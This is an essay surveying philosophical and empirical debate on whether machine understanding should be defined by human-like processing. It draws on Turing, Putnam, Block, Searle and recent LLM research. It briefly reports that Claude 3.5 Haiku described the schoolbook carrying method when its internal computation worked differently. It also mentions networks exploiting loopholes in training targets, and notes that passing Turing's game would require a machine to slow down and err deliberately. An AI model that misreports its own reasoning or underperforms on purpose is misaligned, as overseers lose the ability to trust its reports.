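# Whether differences between human and neural-network information processing should shape how we define machine understanding

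## What "understanding" means and how human cognition enters the definition

Machine understanding is a machine's grasp of a concept, a fact or a subject. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what that grasp requires, and in particular about whether a machine must process information as people do. Most of the recent debate concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that developers usually then train further to follow instructions and reason. LLMs now do much that would count as understanding in a person, often by methods that no person uses.

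*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes, for example, how its LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One process estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, however, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Newer models often do write out their working, including carries, but the written steps do not establish how the model computes the answer internally. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carry from the internal activity of a small open model, Olmo-3, but replacing it with the opposite carry rarely changed the answer in the way longhand addition predicts. Dalton knew of no earlier work establishing that a reasoning model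 uses a conventional algorithm internally.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a model's method matters as soon as someone has to rely on an answer they cannot check. Their example is a doctor consulting a model about a puzzling case. A score of 95% on a diagnostic test is some reassurance, but a model can earn that score through shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The model's record on similar cases would help more, but the doctor cannot tell which cases are similar without knowing what disease the patient has, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. So the doctor needs to know something about the process behind the answer. This is a good reason to care about the method, but it does not yet show that it matters whether the method is human.

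### How an LLM differs from a brain

Neural networks resemble brains partly because they grew out of a model of the brain cell. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces their foundation to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Today's networks still store what they have learned in the strengths of the connections between units, an idea from neuroscience. Many later advances drew much less on the brain, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

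Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain how an LLM works in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each list based on the text before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but no longer reflect the animal if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the network's billions of connection strengths, called parameters, to make that token slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over a vast body of text, then train the model on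 examples of instructions and good replies, on human ratings of its answers and, for reasoning models, on producing intermediate steps before the answer.

Almost every stage of this differs from how a person learns. The training signal is a score for predicting text, and later for giving answers that raters prefer or that a program can verify. Some critics infer that so simple a target cannot produce anything sophisticated. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution's targets, survival and reproduction, are also simple, yet produced territorial defence and social bonds. Developers train LLMs on trillions of tokens, thousands of times more language than a person encounters while growing up. The human brain, however, is far larger than an LLM. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* puts it at 86 billion neurons and about 600 trillion connections, some 300 times its figure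 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It adds, though, that a bee manages complex tasks with around 100,000 neurons.

People also learn through their bodies. A child learns about bags, popcorn and other people by seeing and handling them, whereas an LLM trained only on text has only descriptions. Many current models also take in images, sound or video, which narrows this gap, but they still don't live among the things they describe. They also don't keep learning as people do. A network's parameters stay fixed while it runs, whereas The Transmitter's *The brain in theory: an excerpt* points out that the corresponding connection strengths in the brain keep changing. An LLM can use the text it is given, but doing so doesn't change its parameters.

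The last difference is in the order of processing. Each token passes through the same fixed series of layers, and within each layer many mechanisms operate in parallel, reading from and adding to a shared store of numbers. The brain also does many things at once, but it has specialised regions instead of a regular stack of layers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that, because of its fixed depth, a model of this kind cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. The model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each step becomes input for the next pass.

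### Accounts of understanding

Whether any of these differences counts against an LLM depends on what understanding is. The fullest survey of the possible accounts is *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They want people who ask whether a system understands something to specify the system, the subject matter and the sense of "understand" they mean, and they don't recommend any single account.

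On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to answer questions about it, predict it, and solve problems that involve it. Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use fits this account, as does the common practice of judging AI systems by their scores on standard tests. On this account, a system's internal processing is relevant only as evidence of what else the system can do.

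Model-based accounts define understanding as having internal representations that mirror the structure of the subject. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a recent version, which requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing it models and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn does little to unify different phenomena.

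An older tradition describes understanding as grasping how things connect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build on it and distinguish three grades. A system has conceptual understanding when it links the many appearances of one thing, such as different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such concepts into facts, and principled understanding when it finds a rule that ties many facts together. It is debatable how far this account competes with the other two, because "grasping" a connection is a metaphor. It could mean having an internal structure that contains the connection, or being able to say what would happen if something were different. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the idea as a shared starting point from which the other accounts diverge.

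They show the divergence with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of real observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on a particular test, compared with LOOK-UP's 83%. If understanding means scoring well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If understanding requires an inner model of how distance depends on time, only EQUATION has one. The connection account also favours EQUATION, since nothing in LOOK-UP's table relates the entry for two seconds to the entry for three.

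A defender of the ability-based account can reply by widening the test. If the table covers only whole seconds, then for a fall of 2.5 seconds EQUATION gives about 31 metres and LOOK-UP gives nothing. On this broader notion of ability, the two accounts agree about the programs, but they can still disagree about someone who has the inner model without the ability. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

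The example mainly shows that a test score can play two roles. It may be part of what understanding is, or it may be evidence of something else, such as an inner model or a more general ability. Two researchers who agree on every fact about a system can disagree about whether it understands simply because they assign the score different roles.

Two further requirements can be added to any of these accounts. The first is about origins. Perhaps a system understands strawberries only if its representations trace back to actual strawberries, either directly or through the people who wrote and labelled its training data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a related but stricter view, on which representations get their meaning through perception and action. The second requirement is experience. In an example that Chen and colleagues borrow from the philosopher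 Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. Neither requirement explicitly refers to humans, but both are much easier for people to meet than for LLMs.

Human cognition enters the ability-based, model-based and connection accounts through assumptions about which abilities go together, although these accounts do not mention human beings either. Queloz and Beckmann observe that a person who can explain a thing well can usually also predict it, diagnose its faults and reason about how it might have been otherwise, so one good performance is reasonable grounds for expecting the rest. LLMs do not follow this pattern. Nguyen notes that they can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet make mistakes such as asserting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9,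 and leaves open whether understanding has to take its human form.

### Task, algorithm and physical implementation

The phrase "processes information differently" is ambiguous. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, and Keller and Eisenmann apply his scheme to LLMs. The task level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on. The physical level covers the material that carries out the procedure, such as neurons or silicon. An old mechanical calculator and a pupil with a pencil add numbers by much the same algorithm, since both carry, but in quite different materials. Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds numbers, but it differs from the pupil in both algorithm and material.

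With LLMs, the middle level, the procedure, is the hardest to identify. Engineers know how the chips work, and they wrote the program that specifies each multiplication. But that program is the same whether the network is adding, translating or guessing, so reading it does not reveal how the network adds. The network acquired its procedure for adding through training, and researchers have to discover it by experiment. The task is also less obvious than it looks, because developers train the network to predict text, but the problem it solves on a given occasion may be a sum or a diagnosis.

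How much each of these levels matters depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is an ability, two systems that behave alike in every relevant situation understand equally well, even if their algorithms differ. On a model-based account, the algorithmic level matters directly. Physical implementation matters only to those who think understanding requires living tissue or an experience that only living tissue can produce. A requirement about origins fits none of the levels, because two systems could be identical at all three and have different histories.

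### Performance and competence

What a system does on a particular occasion can mislead observers about what it is able to do. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance from competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can do well in an exam without competence, and one who knows the material can still do badly by panicking.

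Both kinds of mismatch occur in LLMs. A model may do well on test questions because they were in its training data, or fail because the test requires something beyond the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's comparison of two ways to test a model's sensitivity to grammar. One is to ask the model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The direct check often gives better results, so some failures on the explicit question reflect trouble judging sentences, not trouble with grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* gives a similar case, in which a model that could not answer a false-belief test in the required format still assigned probabilities that showed the relevant competence.

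The weak point of the definition is "ideal conditions". People roughly agree on what these are for humans (quiet, rest, clear instructions, perhaps pencil and paper), but nobody has settled the equivalent for LLMs. Some models fail a problem when they must answer briefly but solve it when they can write a longer chain of reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf treat the success as the better guide to competence. That seems right if the model produces the extra text on its own, but much less so if a person has to prompt it with hints. Humans and models should also get the same allowances. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, a researcher might expect near-perfect grammar from a network but overlook the slips that people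 make.

### Three uses of a human standard

A human-centred standard is a test or definition of understanding that takes human cognition as its reference point. There are three ways to use one, and they need different kinds of support.

The definitional use of human cognition makes human-like processing part of what understanding is. For example, someone might hold that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not really understand addition, however many sums it gets right, because it does not add as we do. Millière and Rathkopf call this attitude mechanistic chauvinism. Requiring conscious experience is also definitional, but it concerns a different feature of human minds and needs a separate defence.

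The evidential use treats similarity to humans as evidence about whether a system understands, not as part of the definition of understanding. For example, a high score on the bar exam is good evidence of a law graduate's understanding because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam is meant to detect. The inference from score to understanding relies on a pattern found in people, so someone has to check whether it also holds for the machine.

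A more modest use of human cognition is in test design, where researchers draw on what they know about how humans learn and err to build a test or interpret its results. Psychologists have long faced similar problems with subjects who cannot explain themselves; *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* surveys proposals to bring methods from developmental psychology and animal research into AI evaluation. Borrowing a test can also import an unnoticed assumption. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the subject must say what the character believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann recount that Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and found that GPT-3.5 often still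 answered as if the label had fooled the character. Ullman concluded that such models probably do not track other minds. Later work by Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors occurred because the models had not worked out that a person can see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared once the researchers spelled this out. The task mainly tests reasoning about beliefs when the subject is a child who has handled clear bags, but it also tests knowledge about bags when the subject is a model that has only read about them.

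People arguing about LLMs often switch between these uses without noticing. The sentence "It does not carry the 1, so it does not understand addition" can be read in all three ways. As a definition, it makes carrying part of understanding, so no number of correct sums could refute it. As a claim about evidence, it implies that a system that does not carry will fail somewhere, perhaps on longer numbers, which anyone can test. As advice on test design, it means that sums chosen because schoolchildren get them wrong may miss the model's own errors. A critic who starts with the definition and then supports it with a list of failures on long sums has switched to the claim about evidence, and would have to give up that claim if the next model got those sums right.

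## The argument that human cognition is the wrong yardstick

The argument against requiring human-like processing in a definition of understanding predates the networks it is now applied to. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw a difficulty with the game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, even though he can think. Likewise, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is so different from what people do that the machine could not pass for a person.

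Turing called this objection very strong but said it need not trouble us if some machine can play the imitation game well anyway. That reply helps only when the machine passes. A machine that fails may be unable to think, or it may think in an unfamiliar way, and the game cannot show which is true.

A test that uses human behaviour as its standard can penalise accuracy. In one of Turing's own sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. A machine that gave the correct answer instantly would be easy to spot, so a machine that is good at arithmetic has to slow down and make mistakes to do well on the test.

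Turing gave no weight to a machine's material. Modern computers and the nervous system are both electrical, but Charles Babbage planned an entirely mechanical digital computer in the nineteenth century. Turing concluded that their shared use of electricity is a superficial similarity, and that anyone who wants deeper similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

### One mental state, many materials

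In *The nature of mental states* (1975), Hilary Putnam used a similar idea to argue against the view that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Someone who holds that view has to find a state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could never occur in a creature incapable of pain. Such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cell, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain more than once. But defenders of the view apply it to every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, perhaps hunger, has a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal.

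Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other states. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells ten-cent drinks and accepts five- and ten-cent coins. In its starting state, a ten-cent coin releases a drink and a five-cent coin moves the machine to a waiting state. In the waiting state, five cents buys a drink, ten cents buys a drink and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to its starting state. This description completely specifies how the machine sells drinks without mentioning gears or chips. A mind would need a much longer description, but on Putnam's view anything that satisfied it would have the corresponding mental states, whatever it was made of.

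Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers memory a probable example, but reports that recent critics doubt it is as widespread as philosophers had assumed. This doubt matters less for machines than for octopuses because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, the mere possibility of different physical bases is enough to block the claim that a mental state is identical with one of them.

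Putnam's argument removes the requirement that a mind be made of a particular material, which concerns the physical level in Marr's scheme, but not the requirement that it follow a particular procedure. Two drinks machines that fit the same description pass through the same states in the same order. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a pupil who carries the 1 do not fit the same description, even when they give the same answers. So a person could accept Putnam's argument and still hold that understanding addition requires carrying. Putnam also thought that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but the two methods of adding show that this reason can be weak.

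### Too narrow and too broad

Block extends the argument from materials to procedures by imagining two species with equally good minds that think by different methods. In his example, we meet Martians, trade with them, read their journals and novels, watch their films, and find them about as different from us as we are from one another. Then psychologists from both planets compare notes and discover that the two species' minds work quite differently. Perhaps humans learn what Martians are born knowing. Perhaps Martian brains store many results that ours recalculate, or make inferences from many axioms and few rules while ours use few axioms and many rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude on these grounds that Martians do not think.

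Block calls a theory "chauvinist" if it denies mental properties to systems that have them, and "liberal" if it attributes them to systems that lack them. Suppose a functionalist theory attributes a mind to any system whose inputs, outputs and internal states are related as a person's are, regardless of what they consist of. A rich enough eccentric could manipulate Bolivia's finances until its debits, credits and growth rates were related in the same way. Block takes it as given that the economy would still not have a mind. He doubts that any version of functionalism can avoid both faults, because requirements that exclude Bolivia's economy also tend to exclude some creature with a mind.

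Block adds that some ways of filling in the details of the Martian story would leave no fact of the matter about whether the Martians have minds, and that on others they might not have them. The story therefore supports the claim that a different procedure does not by itself rule out a mind, but not the claim that any procedure is enough for one.

The charge of chauvinism also has limited force, because a theory is chauvinist only if the system it excludes really has the property in question. Requiring carrying for an understanding of addition is too strict if Claude 3.5 Haiku understands addition, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. The Martian case avoids this problem because, before we learn how the Martians think, years of ordinary dealings have already convinced us that they do. With LLMs, researchers often learn about the behaviour and the mechanism together and have no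 settled verdict on either.

### The machine that stores every conversation

Some procedures do seem to rule out intelligence, however good the behaviour they produce. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes one such procedure to refute a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might write that side's lines as his Aunt Bertha would say them, to give it a definite personality. A machine stores these conversations. Each time an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It always has a sensible reply, so it is intelligent by the definition. But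 Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The definition still fails, because a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold in every possible case. A defender could require the replies to come from a process that avoids this explosion of possibilities. Block answers that the definition would then contain a condition on the inner process, and he set out to show that it needs one.

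A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This requires some difference between the machine's behaviour and an intelligent person's, but Block designed the machine so that an hour's conversation would not reveal one. The more persuasive point is that we already discount behaviour in similar cases. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play looks brilliant, but once we learn his method, we credit the grandmasters instead.

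Block's example of a machine that replies from stored conversations shows that the inner process matters, but not that it must be human. Block rules out only processes like this one, so the Martians could still count as intelligent. He also considers a sceptic who objects even to that exclusion, on the grounds that systems that work very differently from us may lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", which we lack and which may be no worse. Block answers that his machine fails because its processing lacks a certain "richness", not because it differs from ours. He suggests that richness may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it.

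An LLM cannot be Block's machine, because no model has anywhere near 10¹⁵⁰⁰ parameters. It can still behave like the machine on a particular test if its training data contained the questions and answers. In practice, we therefore need a way to recognise processing that is rich enough without simply checking whether it resembles our own.

### Misread failures and discounted successes

In a March 2026 paper on anthropocentric bias in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of judging LLMs unfairly. Mechanistic chauvinism means discounting LLMs' successes because they work by methods unlike ours. Auxiliary oversight means assuming that an LLM that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence.

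Animal researchers know that a failed test can be misread. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body and observes whether the animal tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection. An animal may leave the mark alone because it does not recognise itself, or because it has no interest in removing it. Millière and Rathkopf identify three such complications in LLMs. The test may require an extra skill, such as counting along an alphabet, that is easy for people but hard for the model. The model may have too little computation available before it must answer. Or another process may disrupt a good method within the model, as researchers found in a small network that had learned a form of addition.

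This reasoning could easily be used to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions to prevent that. The complication must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the competence being tested. Having to report which of two sentences is better meets both conditions in a test of sensitivity to grammar, because a system could track grammar without being able to report on it. Experimenters can check the first condition by removing the complication and repeating the test. The second requires a judgment about concepts, and people may disagree about it. If a model reasons well about beliefs only when the question states that bags can be transparent, one researcher may regard knowledge of bags as an extra demand while another regards it as part of understanding people.

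Millière and Rathkopf object partly to uneven treatment. Psychologists who study people apply the distinction between performance and competence to both successes and failures, whereas researchers who study LLMs look for the hidden weakness behind a success much more often than the competence behind a failure. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphic bias, but they don't think one bias cures another. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about animal minds that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

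Mechanistic chauvinism raises the deeper problem, because anyone who rejects it has to say what makes a method good, if not its resemblance to ours. The June 2025 preprint proposes that competence should depend on how general and flexible a system's computations are, an answer the journal version leaves out. By this standard, a network that had learned a general procedure for addition could be competent even if no human adds that way. A network that stored a giant table of sums would not be, because it could not apply what it had stored to new numbers.

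This proposal makes Block's "richness" somewhat more specific. In a case like Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, it also lets researchers ask how far the model's method extends instead of comparing it with carrying. If the method works for numbers of any length, the model does well by this criterion. If it works for two-digit numbers but fails on slightly longer ones, the model has something better than a lookup table but short of a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf do not say how much generality is enough, and the criterion probably works best as a matter of degree.

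### Human abilities as a starting point

One objection to this argument is that humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language, and LLMs learn from text that people wrote. It is also unclear what could replace human cognition as the yardstick.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for concepts that guide a search without determining what it must find. A psychologist might begin with human memory, for example, and look for something with a similar function in an animal. The animal's system may store information differently and suit different tasks, which may lead the psychologist to revise the concept of memory. Millière and Rathkopf expect research on LLMs to go through many such rounds, with discoveries about mechanisms changing the concepts and the revised concepts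 guiding the search for mechanisms. The process might end with categories that explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than any from human psychology.

They also warn against definitions that settle the question in advance. If the definition of a competence includes facts about its physical implementation in people, a silicon computer cannot have that competence, whatever it does. The impossibility would be "logical, rather than empirical", in the preprint's words, so no experiment could bear on it. They recommend setting implementation aside and studying algorithms.

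This warning is sound, but it covers less than the charge of mechanistic chauvinism does. It applies to a definition that requires neurons, which excludes silicon by logic, but not to one that requires carrying. The second requirement may be wrong, but it leaves the question open to experiment, because a computer can carry and researchers can check whether it does. The warning also does not refute everyone who thinks that biology matters. Block, following Putnam, points out that science sometimes discovers that a thing with all the usual signs of a natural kind does not belong to it. A biologist could similarly propose that understanding depends on living tissue. That would be a hypothesis rather than a stipulation, so it would need evidence and an explanation of what the tissue contributes.

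Researchers who start from people may also overrate them, a habit Buckner calls anthropofabulation. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner argues that four common complaints about neural networks rely on biased comparisons with people. The complaints are that networks need too much data, break down when their inputs change slightly, are hard to inspect, and exploit loopholes in their training targets instead of solving the problem. Human decisions are also hard to inspect, for instance, and people's explanations of their own choices are often inaccurate. If a fault is common in people we credit with understanding, it cannot show on its own that a network lacks understanding. The fault's frequency and severity may still matter, and those can differ greatly between people and networks.

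In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer take the idea of new categories further by suggesting that machines may already have modes of understanding that are new to us. They compare these modes to species suited to different environments. Large statistical models do well on problems that call for enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding does better where knowledge is limited and the causal mechanisms are strong. Mitchell and Krakauer do not claim that LLMs understand as people do. They propose that researchers find out what each mode is good for instead of ranking them on a scale with humans at the top.

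If understanding comes in different modes, a difference in processing need not be a defect. But talking about modes can also settle the disagreement too easily, since even Block's machine could count as having a "stored-conversation mode" of understanding. Excluding it still takes a requirement that every mode must meet, and generality is the best candidate so far.

### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

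The boldest recent use of these ideas is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues. They argue that current LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Intelligence is broader than the understanding of a particular subject, but their argument also depends on not requiring machines to use human methods.

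Erika Johnson writes for the University of California San Diego that the four authors, who work there, define general intelligence as breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, superhuman ability or a human type of cognitive architecture. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of their answers to critics. They argue that intelligence does not require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, or initiative, since an oracle that spoke only when questioned could be intelligent too.

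They sort their evidence into three tiers, and in February 2026 they claimed only that the best LLMs had reached the first two. The lowest tier includes holding an adequate conversation. Johnson notes that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving problems at doctoral level in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

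A model's success in mathematics can raise its score and also help show whether it merely retrieves stored answers, as Block's machine does. When a model proves something new, neither its programmers nor its training data can have supplied the whole proof. But novelty alone is weak evidence of understanding. Given unlimited time, a simple program could find a proof of any theorem provable under a proof checker's rules by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. The program cannot tell a promising approach from a hopeless one, and few people would say that it understood mathematics. A model that finds a new proof with a feasible amount of computation must search far more selectively. Such a proof is therefore good evidence of general and flexible processing in mathematics, whether or not that processing resembles a mathematician's. It is much weaker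 evidence of how well the model understands other subjects.

The *Nature* comment is less secure where it treats behaviour as sufficient. Daily Nous quotes Chen, Belkin and colleagues as saying that we do not "peer inside their heads" when we judge other people's intelligence, and that the same should apply to machines. Published replies question whether the two cases are comparable. Chen and colleagues also say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On that definition, Block's machine has a model of the world, provided that its stored conversations include the right answers to such questions. Anyone who holds a model-based account of understanding will reply that this ability is evidence of an inner model, not the same thing as having one. It is possible to reject the human yardstick without treating behaviour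 as sufficient, as Millière and Rathkopf do when they insist that researchers look inside the machine.

### Who decides what counts as general

A system can only be general over some range of tasks, and someone has to choose that range. The *Nature* comment starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that this standard is itself human-centred. He argues that a definition based on what people can do cannot then dismiss tasks that involve controlling a body as an anthropocentric extra. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether there is a single thing to measure, and describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". If that is right, a machine can match us in some respects and not in others, and there may be no definite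 answer to whether it has reached the human level overall.

One way to avoid a human range is to include every possible task. Kenny Easwaran, in the same discussion, recommends Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as the best attempt he knows. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

Here μ ranges over all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V_μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The formula doesn't refer to human beings, but it does depend on the choice of a reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Choosing a different computer changes the weights and can change which of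 two agents scores higher. Most of the environments in the sum are also unlike anything that anyone would ask a person or an LLM to deal with.

Block met the same problem when he considered a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind. Its founders would need to know which creatures to include before they had the theory that would tell them. Other sciences handle this problem by starting with a rough, intuitive collection and revising it as they find laws that apply to most of its members. Universal psychology might do the same, but Block expected the result to depend partly on which new creatures we happened to discover first. Millière and Rathkopf's process of repeated revision also has this limitation. It can move far from human psychology, but its results may still be influenced by having started there.

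The choice of what "flexibility" includes is not neutral either. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that needing more data to learn does not make a system less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but if the rules changed, we would expect the faster learner to adapt sooner, and adapting to new rules is an ordinary example of flexibility. So whether needing a lot of data counts against a machine depends on whether we are assessing its skill at one game or its ability to learn new ones.

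These difficulties are often smaller when the question is whether a system understands a particular subject. Asking whether a system understands addition does not require settling what general intelligence is. Addition covers every pair of numbers, and a method that works for all of them is general regardless of anyone's interests. In medicine, by contrast, the possible combinations of symptoms are endless, and doctors care about the ones that real patients have and about the mistakes that do the most harm. Human interests determine which cases matter and how much, but not how a system must work out the diagnosis, so this kind of dependence on people does not bring back the requirement of human-like processing.

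Whether a joke is funny or a remark is insulting depends on how people react, so a system that understands jokes must predict human reactions correctly in a wide range of cases. In subjects like these, human reactions are part of what the system has to understand, although it might still predict them by a method that no human uses.

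## Arguments for keeping human-centred standards

Defenders of human-centred standards appeal to the origin of the concept of understanding, the limits of following rules, the social side of language, or the needs of people who use these systems. They rarely insist that a machine must add numbers the way schoolchildren do. Some of their arguments concern the definition of understanding. Others show only that likeness to humans is useful evidence of understanding, or that tests should allow for what users expect.

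### The concept and the human case

People learned what "intelligent" and "understands" mean by applying the words to other people. A definition that ignored humans might therefore describe something other than intelligence or understanding, just as someone who defined "healthy" as "heavy" would no longer be talking about health.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, uses a version of this argument against the *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. Vannacci argues that we reconstructed the concept of intelligence from the human mind, a natural phenomenon whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. The comment treats people and LLMs as black boxes and judges both by their outputs, but Vannacci thinks that only the human mind is one. When a person solves a problem, intelligence is the only explanation we have. An LLM's behaviour has another explanation, which Vannacci considers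 sufficient, because engineers built the system to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. On this view, anyone who credits an LLM with intelligence would have to show that this mechanism alone cannot account for what it does. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that an LLM's complexity does not make it mysterious, since engineers may be unable to retrace the steps behind a particular answer and still know the principle on which the system works.

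We learn very little about the procedure from this principle. Predicting tokens by statistical optimisation would describe both a network that had stored its answers and one that had learned a general rule, which is the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says of LLMs in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right that learning how something works can undermine the credit we give it. The man who copied moves between two grandmasters lost credit because we learned his actual method, and knowing only that he was trying to win would not have been enough.

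Vannacci's test is also too demanding. A complete account of someone's neurons would explain everything the person did without mentioning understanding, yet few of us would conclude that the person had understood nothing. The neural account and an account in terms of understanding would describe the same process at different levels. Someone could still prefer the more modest description of an LLM because it assumes less, but that preference needs evidence from inside the network.

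The appeal to the human case limits definitions in one way, since any definition must count people who clearly understand something as understanding it. But the definition need not include every feature of those people. Nearly everyone we first called "intelligent" could move about and speak. Chen, Belkin and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking as a counterexample to requiring such abilities, since he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

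### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding, whatever the program did. He imagined himself in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rulebook to pass out characters that Chinese speakers accept as sensible answers. He understands none of the conversation, although he would understand it in English. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it does not understand Chinese either.

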